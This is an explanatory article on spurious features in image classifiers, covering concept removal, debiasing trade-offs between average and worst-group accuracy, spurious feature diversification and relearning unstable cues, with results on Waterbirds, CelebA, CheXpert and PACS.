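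A model with high overall accuracy can still do badly on some groups of images. Two models with almost identical ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, where guessing would get 50%.

### Suppressing a concept in a finished classifier

A developer who cannot retrain a network can still try to remove a concept from its activations. Vitry and colleagues use a frozen network's mistakes to find suspect concepts. To correct a prediction, they subtract those concepts from the penultimate activations, rescale the result to its original length and pass it to the last layer. These are the averages over ten runs:

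| Dataset | Network | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unchanged | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds | Suspect concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | Unchanged | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | Suspect concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | Random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is convincing because removing the same number of random concepts did not help the worst group. The suspect concepts also made sense, since an automatic labelling program described the pictures behind one landbird concept as "bamboo" and those behind the waterbird concepts with labels such as "wave" and "sea". Overall accuracy also rose, because half the birds in this test set were on the "wrong" background.

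The CelebA result is less certain because the score after random removal varied by about 18 points. The CelebA concepts seemed to capture hair shape and length, which are only partly related to gender. Even on Waterbirds, 63.8% is well below the 84.6% that group DRO achieved with background labels and retraining, although the two studies used different networks.

### The cost of giving up a useful cue

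If most waterbirds in the test set are on water, the background helps a classifier identify them. Li and colleagues propose a method that estimates which training pictures are exceptions, then shrinks the activations that separate them from the rest of their class. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 95.7% on a mix of images like the training set's. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 37 points and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.7%. All the other debiasing methods in their comparison also lowered average accuracy on both datasets.

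Whether using an undesirable feature improves average accuracy depends on how often that feature points to the wrong class. Suppose one network uses the background and correctly classifies 99% of pictures whose background matches the object, but only 75% of those whose background conflicts with it. Another network ignores the background and gets 95% of both right. The first network is more accurate on average as long as fewer than one picture in six has a conflicting background. Its accuracy is 97.8% when 5% of pictures conflict and 87% when 50% do.

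Accuracy in the worst group often matters more than the average, though. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Li and colleagues' method lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9% but raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.2% to 70.2%. A hospital might well prefer the network with the lower average, even if its patients closely resembled those in the training data.

### Are many spurious features better than a few?

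Another defence of spurious features is that they can offset one another's mistakes. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training data, grass appeared with cows and brown fur with camels. Of two networks, one uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur.

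| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their average is right, because they agree about the dog and disagree about everything else.

Lin and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of digits with 32 coloured patches, each perfectly correlated with the digit. When each patch's correlation fell to 0.3 in testing, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately, and averaging them raised accuracy to 78.6%. At a correlation of 0.1, they scored about 26% each and 29.3% when averaged. Averaging helped little when there was only one spurious feature, since both networks had learned it.

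An existing method averages the weights of a CLIP network before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% before fine-tuning, 53.8% after, and 63.0% for the averaged network. Preventing overconfidence during fine-tuning raised the averaged network's accuracy to 64.9%. The practical gain is large, but the evidence that diverse spurious features cause it is mainly heatmaps and the theory.

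In the theory, a network has n_v core features and n_s spurious ones. Under shift, each spurious feature independently takes a random value with probability p. Accuracy then rises with the ratio

((1 − p)·n_s + n_v) / √n_s.

The ratio's numerator is the average support for the right class, and its denominator reflects the random disagreement among the spurious features. With p = 0.9, 5 core features and 20 spurious ones, the ratio is 1.57. Averaging two such networks with no features in common doubles the number of both core and spurious features and raises the ratio to 2.21. But doubling only the spurious features lowers it to 1.42. With 5 core features, a network would need more than 125 spurious ones to do better than it does with 20. Much of the benefit of averaging therefore comes from the extra core features. The theory supports combining networks that have learned different things,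 but it doesn't imply that spurious features are better than none.

Averaging the two networks also requires the spurious features to fail independently, which is often unrealistic. For example, a photo of a camel on a motorway has no sand, dunes or desert light, so all three features fail together. The networks must be similarly confident too, or the more confident one will dominate the average. If one has learned far fewer core features, the average can be less accurate than the better network alone.

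### Relearning what a cue means

A cue could be useful in a new setting if the network learned how it relates to the label there. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that this is possible without labels from the new setting. It calls a feature stable if its relation to the label never changes, and unstable if that relation changes.

Suppose a network can recognise cows and camels by shape with 75% accuracy for each, and that in a new region 90% of the animals on sand are cows. The network first guesses the labels from shape alone. Among pictures with sand, it will guess "cow" for 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. This understates the true share because some of the guesses are wrong, but a formula corrects it:

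(0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.90.

The network has now learned that sand indicates a cow here. If the two animals are equally common, it can combine the clues by multiplying their odds. For example, if an animal's shape gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is a cow, and the sand gives odds of 9 to 1, the combined odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

The proof has three main conditions. The stable features must keep the same relation to the label everywhere, and they must predict the label better than chance in the new place. Once the label is known, the stable and unstable features must also carry no further information about each other. This last condition would fail if camels on sand were harder to recognise by shape because they blend in. The network also needs enough unlabelled pictures from the new place, and its predicted probabilities must be accurate.

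In a simulation that met these conditions, ordinary training was 9.9% accurate in the new setting, a method restricted to stable features was 74.9% accurate, and the new method was 89.2% accurate, close to the best possible 90%. The new method also worked well in a second simulation where the independence condition did not hold. The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, relearning the unstable features raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the style. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well.

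In practice, the hardest part is finding the stable features, since a network that could reliably separate them from the unstable ones would already have solved much of the problem. Spurious features can also be useful during training alone. *In-N-Out* (2020) uses them to help predict labels for extra pictures that resemble the training data. It also trains the network to predict the spurious features themselves, so that the network learns better general features.

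### Should a network ignore every undesirable feature?

Removing every undesirable feature makes most sense when nobody knows how the test conditions will change, or when mistakes on a rare group are especially harmful. If the conditions are stable and only average accuracy matters, removal can lower accuracy with no benefit. If the conditions change but the developer can collect unlabelled images from the new setting, relearning the features may be better than ignoring them.

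TAUFE suppresses undesirable features by pushing activations towards zero inside the feature extractor, which could destroy information that a later adaptation would need. A correction to the last layer, or one applied when the network is used, is easier to undo, but a cue that remains in the extractor can regain influence if somebody retrains the last layer on biased pictures.

OAT and TAUFE should improve accuracy on changed images if they make networks ignore backgrounds, but there seems to be no published test of this. Waterbirds would be a good dataset for one. Researchers could train one network on Waterbirds alone, a second with birdless pictures of lakes and forests added as OOD images, and a third with bedrooms added instead, then compare their accuracy on all four combinations of bird type and background. Lakes and forests should be the easiest case because they contain the misleading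 backgrounds. An improvement with bedrooms would be more surprising, and much better evidence that suppression carries over between unrelated images.
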